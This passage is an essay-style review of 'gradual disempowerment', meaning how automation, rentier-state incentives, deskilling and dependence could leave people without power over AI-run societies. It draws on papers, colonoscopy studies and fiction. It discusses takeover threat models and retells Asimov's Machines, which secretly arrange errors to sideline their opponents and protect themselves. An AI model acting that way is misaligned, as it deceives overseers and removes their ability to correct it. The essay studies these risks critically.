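The parents might reply that the child wants them in particular, not a more skilful stranger. Friends and spouses could say the same, and if they are right, people could remain irreplaceable to each other even if machines surpassed them at every task. This is the most hopeful answer to Trout, but it depends on people continuing to prefer each other to machines. Spencer Greenberg, who interviewed Bostrom for the podcast, mentioned a friend who still preferred discussing her problems with him rather than with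 an AI, but no longer felt that way about all of her friends. He wondered how she would feel about him in a year.

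## Why governments and firms might stop serving people they do not need

A life without work depends on somebody else paying for it. In *Player Piano* the government taxes industry and keeps everyone fed, but nothing in the novel would stop it from paying less. Governments and firms in rich countries treat ordinary people fairly well partly because they need workers, taxpayers, customers and soldiers. If machines could fill all these roles, the people in charge would lose a practical reason to look after everyone else.

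Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a future in which AI improves steadily, no machine rebels, and people still lose control of their own societies. They make six claims:

1. Economies, governments and other large systems now mostly produce what people want, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. People keep these systems aligned with their wishes partly through deliberate acts, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because the systems can't run without human labour and thought.
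3. If AI takes over the labour and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where a system already rewards harmful results, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
5. Trouble in one system spreads to the others, since money buys political influence and political influence makes money.
6. If all the systems drift away from human interests together, people become disempowered and may not even be able to feed themselves.

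People have influence simply because others need them, which is easy to overlook because it has been true in every society. When nurses strike, a hospital has to negotiate because it can't run without them. If machines did the nursing, nurses could still have the legal right to strike, but striking would gain them nothing.

### Why a reluctant employer would automate

In the United States, consumers account for about 70% of spending, and labour's share of income has stayed near 60% for over a century. Kulveit and colleagues take these figures as a sign that people in the economy mostly produce things for other people. Farmers, drivers and baristas supply coffee to strangers because the strangers have money, which they earn mainly by doing useful work themselves. If AI did the work, less of the money would reach workers, and firms would have less reason to make what workers want.

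CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* uses an imaginary firm, Hammer Co., to show how competition can put people out of work without anyone intending it. The owner has known her workers' families for years and doesn't want to dismiss anyone. Then a competitor buys robots that make hammers faster and more cheaply. Most customers want the cheapest hammer, so she must buy the robots too or close.

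Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, expect large office firms to automate from the bottom up. Managers first hire fewer beginners, because that is less painful than dismissing staff. As AI improves, a recession or a bad quarter gives them a reason to lay off their remaining junior employees, and then the middle managers. Eventually only the top executives remain, and some boards may do without them too, though Drago and Laine call this last step their most speculative. The employment gap among young Americans in jobs exposed to AI fits the start of this sequence, but nothing so far shows that the rest will follow.

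Expectations can speed up the process. A firm that thinks AI will soon do its accounting has little reason to train accountants, and students have little reason to study the subject. People then become less competitive before machines can fully match them.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people may live well but their share of influence shrinks, from absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to meet basic needs or keep basic freedoms.

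| | Relative disempowerment | Absolute disempowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | People grow richer but direct a shrinking part of what the economy does | People cannot afford food, land or energy |
| Culture | Human art and customs thrive at the margins | People cannot follow the culture around them, or it harms them |
| State | Services run well and elections continue, but votes change little | Officials and machines treat people as a nuisance or a threat |

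Suppose people's incomes double while the economy grows a hundredfold, and AI systems or the few people who own them control the rest of the spending. Most people would feel better off, but their share of all spending would fall from nearly 100% to about 2%. Whether this is a catastrophe depends on what else people can still control. Kulveit and colleagues think it would be an enormous loss even if nobody became poorer, because humanity could no longer decide what to do with most of its resources.

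### Ideas without human carriers

Kulveit and colleagues treat songs, customs and beliefs as competing for human carriers, somewhat as parasites and helpful bacteria compete for hosts. A belief that ruins its believers usually dies out with them, which limits the harm it can do. If AI systems write, recommend and repeat ideas, a harmful belief could keep spreading even if few people believed it.

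Some writers see an early example of AI behavior spreading between models in "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile character that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and developers later trained new models on those texts. Other companies' models can now take on the same character after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm, and developers usually adjust their public models to suppress the character, so people have been able to correct this case. It shows that a pattern can pass from one model to another through human writing, but not that people would be unable to stop a worse one.

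Humans may lose influence over culture well before machines work alone. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI models, suggests that workers will first have to compete with teams of people and AI assistants. For example, a newspaper whose editors let an AI model choose the stories and the angle could publish ten times as many articles as a rival that decides everything itself, but those articles may no longer reflect what the editors would have thought important. If readers accepted them, the rival would have to adopt the same method, even though every article would still carry a human byline.

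### Governments that need no taxpayers or soldiers

Kulveit told CBS News that states need citizens "because we pay taxes and we fight for the states in the military". The need for educated workers and willing soldiers gave governments a reason to build schools and extend political rights. Kulveit and colleagues believe this need also helped turn autocracies such as South Korea and Taiwan into democracies after about two generations.

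Even a dictator needs people to run the police. Soldiers may refuse to fire on a crowd from their own neighbourhoods, and a ruler who expects them to refuse may not give the order. Replacing those soldiers with autonomous weapons would remove this restraint. AI could also help the police predict and prevent protests. Laws offer less protection if AI systems draft and interpret them in such detail that citizens can't understand their own rights without another AI system.

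People would use their remaining power to make up for what they had lost, but Kulveit and colleagues think this could leave them more exposed. If wages collapsed, for instance, voters could demand that the government tax AI companies and send everyone a monthly payment. The payment would prevent hunger but, as in *Player Piano*, it would make people dependent on a government that no longer depended on their taxes. Voters might also ask the government to ban manipulative AI content, and officials could use the same powers to silence critics. Companies could spend their growing profits on lobbying against both measures.

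This is the most original part of the argument, because it explains why familiar checks and balances might not work. But the danger it describes is not inevitable. Welfare states already pay millions of people who depend on them, and many have remained democratic. It would be new, however, for nearly everyone in a country to depend on such payments and hardly anyone to pay for them.

### What oil states show

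Some governments already get much of their money without needing their people's work. Political scientists call them rentier states, because they live on rents from a natural resource such as oil. Drago and Laine build their argument on the "resource curse", the tendency of resource-rich countries to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with more varied economies. A government with oil gains little revenue from better schools. They use "intelligence curse" by analogy to mean the loss of any incentive to invest in people once AI produces the wealth.

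Drago and Laine answer the common objection that parents will always want human teachers by arguing that demand is not enough. Governments pay for schools partly because educated children grow up to be productive taxpayers. Without that return, parents would have to pay the teachers themselves, and many would have no income.

However, their figures on government revenue complicate the comparison. Norway gets about 30% of its state revenue from oil, and the Democratic Republic of the Congo gets about a third from mining, yet Norway is one of the richest and happiest countries in the world, while almost three-quarters of Congolese people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. Congo has also suffered long wars, so its poverty can't all be due to minerals. Bad government may also be a cause of resource dependence rather than a result, since it can ruin a country's other industries and leave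 it dependent on oil or copper.

Oman and Equatorial Guinea make a fairer comparison, which Drago and Laine take from the political scientists Eibl and Hertog. Both countries were desperately poor in the 1970s, and each then had a single autocrat for decades. Both earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from resources between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, where the president's circle kept the money, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109.

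Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference to what rulers feared. Where a revolt seemed likely, as in Oman, rulers bought support with hospitals and schools. This suggests that people can get a share of the wealth even when their work isn't needed, as long as they can threaten a revolt. Drago and Laine reply that a frightened ruler may return to repression later, and that surveillance and cheap autonomous drones could make revolt hopeless. If Eibl and Hertog are right about Oman, automated policing would threaten people more than automated factories would, because it would remove rulers' reason to share the wealth.

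Norway offers a more peaceful way out. It saved its oil income in a fund now worth more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per citizen. When it found oil, it was already a stable democracy with honest officials, working courts and a critical press. Drago and Laine also cite a study by Masi and Ricciuti in which most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already highly democratic did not. Rich democracies might therefore survive the arrival of AGI better than most countries.

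Norway is only a partial test, because about 70% of its revenue comes from other sources. Norwegians still work, pay taxes and staff the army and the police. No oil state has ever been able to do without its people altogether. Oil also runs out or loses its value, which is one reason Saudi Arabia is trying to develop other industries and has begun to reform its treatment of women. A government funded by AI would have no such reason to prepare for needing people again. Oil states show that governments often neglect people they don't need and that good institutions can prevent this, but they don't show how long those institutions would last if nobody's work mattered.

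### One set of machines, two societies

*Manna*, a 2003 novel by Marshall Brain, shows the same technology under two forms of ownership. The narrator's first job is at Burger-G, a fast-food restaurant in Cary, North Carolina, that installs Manna, a program that tells each worker through a headset what to do next. Manna replaces the managers before the workers, so workers can no longer hope to become managers.

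Other companies adopt the system, and robots that can see take over the physical work. The narrator, by then a teacher, loses his job to Manna too and has to move into a huge, cheaply built housing project. The government feeds the residents and keeps them safe, but they have almost no chance of leaving. Drugs in the water prevent them from having children, so the few people who own the machines can let them die out without killing anyone.

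Two women then tell the narrator that he may move to Australia because his father bought shares in the Australia Project years ago. Everyone in the project gets a share of what the machines make, and people spend their time as they like. The narrator's labour is worth as little there as it was in America, but he lives well because the community owns the machines.

Brain makes a strong case that automation alone doesn't decide how people live. The narrator's escape is less encouraging, because he did nothing to earn his place, and his neighbours in the housing project stay behind because nobody bought them shares while there was still money to do so. By the time they need a new system, they can't use strikes, savings or political influence to demand one. If the novel is right, people must spread ownership while their work still gives them bargaining power.

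Shared ownership also leaves some questions about power open. Nearly everyone in the Australia Project accepts implants that connect their nervous systems to computers, giving up most of their privacy in return for safety. Whoever controlled those computers would have far more power than an ordinary shareholder. Brain also assumes that no stronger country takes the project's land and machines, but the project would need somebody to protect them.

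### Property, votes and loyal machines

Owning part of the machines could protect people in a world without work, because they would share in the profits. But most people own too little to live on, and wealth may lose its influence when the economy changes quickly. Kulveit and colleagues cite the writer Beren Millidge, who points out that England's landed aristocrats began the industrial revolution in a very strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs. Many aristocrats stayed rich, however, so their decline is better evidence that owners can lose relative influence than that they would go hungry.

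Voting may protect people more than *Gradual Disempowerment* or *The Intelligence Curse* suggests. Retired people do little paid work and don't serve in the army, yet democratic governments pay them large pensions and hesitate to cut them. Pensioners have two advantages that a fully unemployed population would lack. Younger workers support them, partly because they expect to grow old themselves, and the officials and soldiers who respect election results are human. If machines enforced the law, votes would matter only if the machines obeyed the winners of elections. A constitution that gave several independent bodies control over those machines might therefore protect people better than the right to vote alone.

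A more optimistic objection is that AI systems could defend people's interests. If everyone had a capable AI adviser that did what its user wanted, a tenant could negotiate with a landlord's lawyers and a citizen could understand a complicated law. But a loyal adviser could not save the owner of Hammer Co. from her competitor, and its honest advice would be to buy the robots. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that making each AI system loyal to its user is not enough, because competition between users causes the problem.

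They still recommend AI delegates that represent people faithfully. Such delegates might help competitors agree on rules that none of them would adopt alone, such as keeping human judges or taxing automated firms. This could work if the delegates were about equally good, but a tenant would still lose to a richer landlord who could buy a better one.

### Would people let it happen?

In the essay *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) finds it implausible that a society would drift into powerlessness without a fight. He criticises accounts of gradual decline for technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and society merely adjusts. In his reading, the many feedback loops that Kulveit and colleagues describe all make matters worse, and people only look on. Yet people organised in earlier periods of upheaval. English textile workers smashed power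 looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s.

Jedlička imagines the population splitting into two camps. People whose incomes depended on AI companies would defend the new order, while those who had lost their jobs or independence would oppose it. Conflict might break out long before machines could do everything, because people act on what they expect. A bank can fail because its customers believe it will and withdraw their money, and a belief that AI is about to make everyone useless could be just as disruptive. He calls such a break a "social singularity".

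He also doubts that all countries would follow the same path. The European Union, with its tradition of protecting workers, might absorb the loss of jobs better than the United States, and China's Communist Party might control the use of AI more tightly. Kulveit and colleagues partly anticipate this objection, arguing that a country that limited AI to protect its people might fall behind its rivals, so that the most powerful economies would be those whose citizens had the least influence. That problem is serious for one country acting alone, but less serious for a group of large countries with common rules.

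Jedlička is right that resistance belongs in any realistic forecast, but his examples also show that its effect depends heavily on timing. The machine-breakers, as he acknowledges, had little lasting direct effect. The American screenwriters who went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules on AI had bargaining power because studios still needed them to write. Skilled professionals may be better placed to organise than weavers were, but only while employers still need them.

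### Governing by emergency

People might miss their chance to resist because each step looks harmless. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, suggests this could happen through "policy myopia", the habit of dealing with visible crises while neglecting slow, hidden risks. AI systems that choose what people see would amplify whatever attracts attention, and officials would move staff and money from prevention to emergencies. With more emergencies to handle, officials would leave more decisions to fast AI systems and lose the ability to question them. The values in those systems would stay fixed while people's values changed.

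Sahoo turns this into a formula. If *C* is people's capacity to challenge AI decisions and *D* is the share of decisions they delegate, then each year

C(next year) = C × (1 − 0.08*D* − 0.09)

The 0.09 applies only when the capacity goes unused. If officials delegate everything and never use their own judgement, they lose 17% of their capacity each year and have about 6% left after fifteen years. Sahoo uses similar assumptions and places the point of no return after 15 to 20 years. Other values for the two rates move it anywhere between 8 and 50 years.

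Sahoo's model gives the same outcome for every set of rates because its formula lets capacity shrink or stay level but never grow, so this consistency is not the reassurance Sahoo takes it to be. The equation cannot represent a country that trains new experts after a scandal. The historical evidence is weak too. Sahoo reports that American federal spending on prevention fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024, and gives these sums as about 86% and 52% of all federal spending, which is impossible because the federal budget runs to trillions. The figures for years should therefore be disregarded, but the mechanism they are meant to measure is familiar from ordinary politics, where people may fail to organise against a loss of power that never makes the news. This mechanism answers part of Jedlička's criticism.

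### Proposals to keep people in charge

Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment. They would begin by measuring it. Statisticians could record AI's share of national income separately from the shares of labour and capital, and count how many major company decisions AI systems make. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) cautions that the concept still lacks a formal definition, even in the narrower field of military AI. A useful measure would have to distinguish harmless delegation from loss of power. For Sienicki and Sienicki, the difference depends on whether people can still reverse the arrangement.

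Governments could also require human approval for critical decisions, forbid AI systems to own property, and tax the revenue of automated firms to subsidise human work. Margaret Mitchell, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, proposes "strategic friction", stopping an automated process at set points so that a person has to think about it. Sahoo recommends giving prevention agencies budgets that cannot be diverted in an emergency. All these measures take time or money, so firms and governments will be tempted to evade them. This is why Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI to work mostly as stopgaps.

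Drago and Laine prefer to change the incentives. Their plan has three parts:

- **Avert:** protect society against AI disasters such as engineered pandemics, so that fear of them doesn't persuade governments to put all powerful AI under central control.
- **Diffuse:** build AI that makes people more productive, and later give everyone AI systems that answer to them personally.
- **Democratize:** strengthen democratic institutions before economic pressure weakens them.

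Drago has a stake in this plan because he co-founded Workshop Labs, whose privacy-preserving approach to AI he presents in the Future of Life Institute podcast episode *Breaking the Intelligence Curse (with Luke Drago)* (2025). The plan is sensible while people and AI work better together than AI does alone. After that, a personal AI system would keep its owner in the economy only if it could earn money in competition with companies running millions of better systems.

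If human work is worth little, people need a claim on what the machines produce. The economist Kaushik Basu, in a 2026 column in Mint, proposes a special tax on the wealth of the super-rich, with the proceeds going to people on low incomes. He thinks owners of AI could otherwise become more powerful than most governments. A public fund like Norway's would give citizens a claim on capital instead of a yearly transfer, but it would have to be much larger than Norway's. If the Norwegian government paid out 3% of its fund each year, each citizen would receive about $9,000, which is far too little to live on there. A fund that owned much of a far richer AI economy could pay more, but the government managing it could also withhold everyone's income. Shares that people held directly, as in *Manna*, would be harder to take away, although people short of money might sell them.

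Legal ownership may not be enough to keep humans in control. *How to Count AIs* (2026) is a legal proposal for "A-corps", corporations that humans own and AI systems run. It considers the objection that such companies would speed up gradual disempowerment, and answers that the profits of automation have to go somewhere and human owners would at least have a claim to them. But if an AI system had goals of its own and ran the company well, the owner might find it worthwhile to let it use some of the company's assets for those goals, as a kind of salary. Each such bargain would involve no theft and might make the owner richer, but it would also give machines control of a little more of the economy.

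Promises to share the profits later are not much safer. OpenAI originally capped its investors' returns so that, if AGI came to dominate the economy, profits above the cap would go to the rest of the world. Drago and Laine note that by April 2025 the company was already working to remove the cap.

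## What is lost when machines make the decisions

People may also hand power to machines for good reasons and end up with a result nobody would have chosen. If an AI system gives better advice than human experts, an official who follows it will usually do better than one who doesn't. But officials who always follow it get no practice in deciding for themselves, and in time they can no longer tell good advice from bad. By then the country may rely on the system too heavily to switch it off.

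### Joy and the Unabomber

Bill Joy, the co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, brought this argument to a wide audience with *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000), an essay for Wired magazine. Joy writes that when he met the inventor Ray Kurzweil in 1998, Kurzweil gave him part of a forthcoming book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, which predicted that people would become nearly immortal by merging with robots. Joy was most troubled by a passage in it that Kurzweil had quoted from someone else.

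The passage supposes that machines can do everything better than people, and considers two cases. In the first, the machines make their own decisions. As society becomes more complex, people leave more decisions to machines because the results are better, until the decisions that keep society running are too complex for people to make. The writer doesn't expect people to hand over power deliberately, or the machines to seize it. Eventually people depend on the machines so much that turning them off "would amount to suicide". In the second case, a small elite keeps control of the large machines and no longer needs anyone else's work.

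Joy discovered only when he turned the page that the writer was Theodore Kaczynski, the former mathematician known as the Unabomber. Kaczynski's bombs killed three people over 17 years, and one bomb badly injured Joy's friend David Gelernter, a computer scientist. The passage comes from Kaczynski's manifesto, *Industrial Society and Its Future* (1995), which The New York Times and The Washington Post published in the hope of ending the attacks.

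Joy called Kaczynski's actions murderous and criminally insane, but he saw "some merit in the reasoning" and felt "compelled to confront it". He was right to separate the actions from the argument, since the argument doesn't depend on who wrote it and nothing in the passage justifies violence. But he barely developed the point about dependence. Most of his essay concerns robots, engineered organisms and tiny machines that might copy themselves out of control.

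Joy also raised his worries with Danny Hillis, a designer of supercomputers. Hillis replied that people would merge with robots gradually and get used to it. He seemed at peace with this, but the drift into dependence on machines that Kaczynski described is also gradual, and people could get used to losing control just as easily.

### Why switching off gets harder

An example with invented figures shows how people can become trapped even if the machine never improves. An office approves or rejects 1,000 benefit claims a month. An AI system gets 950 right. An experienced official working alone gets 900 right, and her mistakes are independent of the system's. After some years of approving the system's decisions, she is out of practice and would get only 700 right.

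| Per 1,000 claims | In practice | Out of practice |
|---|---|---|
| AI errors she notices | 45 of 50 | 35 of 50 |
| Correct AI decisions she wrongly disputes | 95 | 285 |
| Share of her objections that are right | 32% | 11% |
| Extra errors if the office switches the AI off | 50 | 250 |

At first about one in three of her objections is right, so the office gains by rechecking every claim on which she and the system disagree. Later only one in nine is right, and her managers have good reason to stop listening to her. The loss from switching off the AI has grown fivefold, although the AI is exactly as good as before.

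She is trapped only if she really loses her skill and the office can't retrain her quickly. The argument also rests on the assumption that somebody still knows which decisions were right.

### Forster's Machine

In Forster's *The Machine Stops* (1909), people live alone in underground rooms, where the Machine supplies food, air, music and conversation by screen. It has no plan to rule them and doesn't need to be more intelligent than they are. Its designers left full directions when they died, but each of their successors mastered only a portion. Year by year people serve the Machine "with increased efficiency and decreased intelligence", until nobody understands the whole of it.

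When the Machine begins to fail, a woman named Vashti complains of gasping sighs in her music, and others complain of stinking bath water and mouldy artificial fruit. They all grow used to the faults, and Vashti comes to hear the sighs as part of the melody. Each new fault then seems only slightly worse than what they already accept. Their loss differs from that of the official, who can no longer tell which decisions are wrong, because they notice the faults at first and then stop objecting.

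In E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops", the beds fail to appear one night. The committee in charge of repairs admits that the Mending Apparatus needs mending, and people are so touched by its frankness that they agree to wait. The inhabitants of Sumatra are asked to study the central power station, even though it is in France. Nobody can escape to the surface, because the authorities abolished respirators years earlier. Hardly anyone protested at the time, since almost everyone had stopped wanting to go outside. Then the communication system breaks down, and the people of the city die.

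Forster makes the collapse total by having one Machine do everything, including its own repairs. Real countries have many separate systems, so a failure would probably be less complete. But a society might still lose its means of escape without any plot to remove it, as happens with the respirators, because a backup that nobody uses looks like waste until people need it.

### Machines that manage everyone well

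In Isaac Asimov's short story "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), four Machines run the world economy without breaking down, and war and unemployment have ended. Like Vonnegut's EPICAC, they plan production, but they also have an aim of their own, because their makers built them never to harm a human being or allow one to come to harm through inaction. Engineers used each generation of Machines to design the next, so people can no longer check the Machines' calculations.

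Stephen Byerley, the head of the world government, notices small errors that the Machines shouldn't make. A steel company produces too much and a canal falls behind schedule. He suspects sabotage by the Society for Humanity, a movement that opposes the Machines. The robot psychologist Susan Calvin thinks the Machines foresaw that members of the Society would disobey them, and arranged the errors so that those members would lose their influence with as little harm as possible. In her view, the Machines protect themselves because they have concluded that humanity would suffer without them. They don't explain this because the knowledge might hurt people's pride.

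Byerley objects that mankind has lost its say in its own future. Calvin answers that it never had one, because economic and social forces that nobody understood had always decided what happened. Her reply is strong, but it proves less than she thinks. People couldn't control a depression, but they could argue about its causes, vote out a government and try something else. In Asimov's world, anyone who seriously tries something else quietly loses his position, which people never accepted when they agreed to take the Machines' advice.

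Calvin also cannot know that the Machines are right. She trusts them because of how their makers designed the first ones, and because life has improved. If the Machines were making a mistake that emerged slowly, they would already have removed the people best placed to object.

### What happened to doctors who used AI

The most direct evidence on whether AI makes experts lose their skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. Near the end of 2021, the centres introduced an AI system that marks suspected growths on the screen, and then used it on some days but not others. The main comparison covers only examinations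 done without AI, in roughly the three months before the system was introduced and the three months after.

| | Examinations | Doctors found at least one adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before the AI system arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, with the system off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, with the system on | 734 | 25.3% |

The doctors' unaided detection rate fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Differences in the patients' age and sex did not explain the fall. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to help become less motivated and focused without it. If so, earlier trials may have overstated AI's benefit by comparing it with doctors whose unaided work had already suffered from using it.

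The bottom row of the table is a reason for doubt, because doctors using AI didn't beat their old detection rate of 28.4%, even though randomised trials had found that AI raises detection by about 8 percentage points. They may have become less attentive on all days, or something else may have lowered detection throughout the second period. Poland suspended its screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors or different patients could account for part of the fall. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI in London, also warned against blaming AI alone. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed, although these were too rare for the study to measure well.

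Two experiments that Budzyń and colleagues cite make over-reliance more plausible. In one, doctors moved their eyes less during colonoscopy with AI help. In the other, doctors reading breast X-rays detected less when they expected AI support. But a doctor who looks less carefully because she expects help may still have the skill to look carefully, and her performance could recover soon after the help stops.

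A Norwegian trial tested whether using AI changes doctors' own skill at colonoscopy. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted the examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

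| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group changed significantly between the first phase and the last. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped, so any harm may be temporary.

This is encouraging, but it's a weak test of what happens to people who come to depend on AI. The experienced Norwegian doctors found no more polyps with the system than without it, so they may never have relied on it. The margin of error for that group also includes a fall of about 5 percentage points. Among the inexperienced doctors, three did 25 examinations or fewer in the last phase, and all seven were still learning, which could hide a loss of skill.

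Other research is also inconclusive. A review, *Augmentation or erosion*, found direct evidence of lost clinical skill in only one study, the Polish one. A three-year study by Okumura and colleagues found that doctors' unaided detection did not decline after AI was introduced, which an editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, called a "reassuring signal". Pedersen and colleagues caution that the doctors may have improved with experience over that time. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) reported that doctors who had trained with AI later got better results, but the study included only six people.

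Routine help from AI probably makes some experts less attentive, but nobody has shown that they permanently lose their skill. The doctors in these studies all still performed the examination themselves, and AI only pointed things out on the screen. The official in the benefits office has stopped doing the work, which is likely to be worse for her skill, but none of the studies covers that situation.

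### Getting a lost skill back

Asimov's "The Feeling of Power" (1958) describes a society where computers have done all calculation for so long that nobody can multiply. Myron Aub, a low-ranking technician, works out how to do arithmetic with pencil and paper by studying ancient computers, and his superiors are amazed. The army plans to put a man in each missile to do the sums in its interstellar war with Deneb, because men are cheaper than computers. Aub kills himself over this use of his discovery.

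Aub succeeds because people designed those old computers, and arithmetic was still visible in how they worked. He would learn much less from an AI model. Nobody writes its method down step by step, because training sets billions of numbers inside it, and researchers can explain only some of what those numbers do. Books and recordings would help people relearn a skill, but one such as spotting a flat polyp takes practice with someone who already has it. A society could probably recover more easily from a lapse of a few years, while the old experts were still alive, than from a lapse of two generations.

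The army's plan also shows that bringing people back into a process doesn't always benefit them. The men in the missiles take part in the decisions, but they are there because they cost less than a computer.

### Scientists who can only interpret

Ted Chiang's short story about the loss of discovery takes the form of a journal editorial. Chiang (2000) published it in *Nature* as "Catching crumbs from the table" and collected it two years later as "The Evolution of Human Science", according to Black Gate's *Birthday Reviews*. The superior minds are "metahumans", people whose parents chose a gene therapy for them before birth. They share their findings through a direct brain-to-brain link that ordinary people can't use. No human scientist has submitted original research to the journal for 25 years.

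The remaining scientists practise hermeneutics, or interpretation. They decipher rough translations of metahuman papers, take apart metahuman devices to learn how they work, and observe metahuman laboratories from a distance. Nobody is poor, and humans are in no danger of extinction. The editorial argues the work is still worthwhile because metahumans may overlook things that matter to ordinary people. For instance, they might never think to look for a treatment that gradually raised an adult's intelligence to their own level.

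Chiang's scientists can understand some of the answers, but they no longer choose the questions. *Science as Hermeneutics* (2020), a post on the science blog 4gravitons, already called this picture "oddly familiar", and mathematicians who now write guides to machine-assisted proofs are doing something close to it. But people chose the Riemann hypothesis as a problem long before a machine worked on it. They could also use a computer to confirm the proof before anyone fully understood it, whereas no program can confirm in the same way that a tax reform is fair.

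### Trusting what nobody understands

Nearly everyone already depends on things they don't understand. An airline passenger can't judge the design of a wing, and a patient can't check a surgeon's technique. Few city dwellers could feed themselves if the shops closed. Life would be far poorer if people used only what they could explain. Most people don't feel that engineers or surgeons have taken away their freedom, and on this view relying on AI is no different from relying on other experts.

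Dependence is not bad in itself. Airline passengers who don't understand wings are safe because other people do. Inspectors can ground an aircraft, investigators study crashes, and rival engineers have an incentive to point out bad designs. If no human could follow an AI system's reasoning, its users would be relying on something no human could inspect.

People can also judge an adviser by results. Someone who knows no physics can tell whether a weather forecaster is reliable by comparing the forecasts with the weather. This works well for frequent decisions with quick results, but badly for going to war or rewriting a constitution, where there are few cases and the results may take decades to appear. Governments should therefore be slowest to delegate the decisions that matter most, even to a system with an excellent record on smaller ones.

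Copies of one AI model are also more likely than human experts to all make the same error. Doctors have different teachers and different weaknesses, so a second opinion often catches a mistake. If AI takes over judgement in most professions at once, a country that wants to return to human experts may have few left in any of them.

### Keeping people in practice

The pauses that Margaret Mitchell calls "strategic friction" could slow the drift toward letting machines decide. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), she and three colleagues argue that the risks to people grow as users give up more control to a system. One of their examples is a false alarm in 1980, when American computers showed more than 2,000 Soviet missiles on their way. Bomber crews prepared to take off, but staff checked the warning against other systems and found that it was wrong.

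The staff had other instruments to consult and knew how to read them. A pause would do little to help the benefits official who is out of practice, because she would probably approve whatever was on her screen. Friction therefore has to be combined with regular practice. Days without AI may not be enough, because the Polish doctors had such days and did worse on them. Budzyń and colleagues suggest studying "cognitive forcing", techniques that make people think for themselves instead of accepting a recommendation. For example, the official could record her own decision on some claims before seeing the system's. Her managers would then notice if her judgement began to slip, while there was still time to retrain her.

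When a machine is better at a task, keeping people in practice by having them work without it leads to worse results. In the second period of the Polish study, doctors found adenomas in about three more patients per hundred with the system on than with it off. If the system caused that difference, a hospital that switches it off to keep its doctors in practice will miss some adenomas that it could have found with the system on.

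## Humans kept as pets

People who can no longer judge or replace the machines they rely on will be safe only if the machines treat them well. Several famous engineers have compared this future to life as a pet dog, and some of them sounded quite happy about it. The machines would need a reason to keep people that outweighed the burden of doing so, and that reason would have to last even if the machines redesigned themselves. The lives of kept people could range from adventure to confinement in a padded room.

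### Shannon's dogs and Musk's Labrador

Butler compared people with dogs and horses in 1863, but the version people quote today comes from Claude Shannon, the mathematician who founded information theory. In *Profile of Claude Shannon*, an interview for the August issue of the magazine Omni, Liversidge (1987) asked Shannon whether he could imagine being friends with a robot. Shannon said he could, very easily. He saw no limit to what machines could do, and could picture a future in which "we will be to robots as dogs are to humans".

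TechRadar's *Quote of the day by tech pioneer Claude Shannon* gives a longer version, in which he adds that he is "rooting for the machines". Shannon said almost exactly that earlier in the interview, when Liversidge asked whether strong chess computers depressed him. Someone later joined the two answers, so Shannon now seems to hope for a time when people become like dogs. When the interview turned to whether machines would replace people, he said he didn't know. In 1989 he told Horgan, in *Profile of Claude Shannon, Inventor of Information Theory*, that machines wouldn't take over "so long as we build them". That reassurance would no longer apply if machines started building machines, as Good expected.

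In March 2015, Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, appeared on the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson's radio programme StarTalk. He said that people would be like a pet Labrador to a superintelligence if they were lucky. Snyder (2015), in *Apple's co-founder*, quotes only the words "pet Labradors" and omits the condition, so readers can't tell that Musk meant being a pet Labrador as the good outcome.

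Snyder mainly discusses Steve Wozniak, who co-founded Apple and told a technology conference in Austin in June 2015 that the idea of machines in charge had once scared him but now comforted him. He thought the machines would be clever enough to know that they must preserve nature, which includes people. He also thought they would help us because we were the "gods originally". He didn't expect any of this for hundreds of years.

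His argument from nature is weak. People know they depend on nature and still drive species to extinction. Even good conservation protects species more than individuals. A park ranger may shoot some deer to keep the herd healthy, and a machine that wanted to conserve humanity might decide that ten thousand people were enough.

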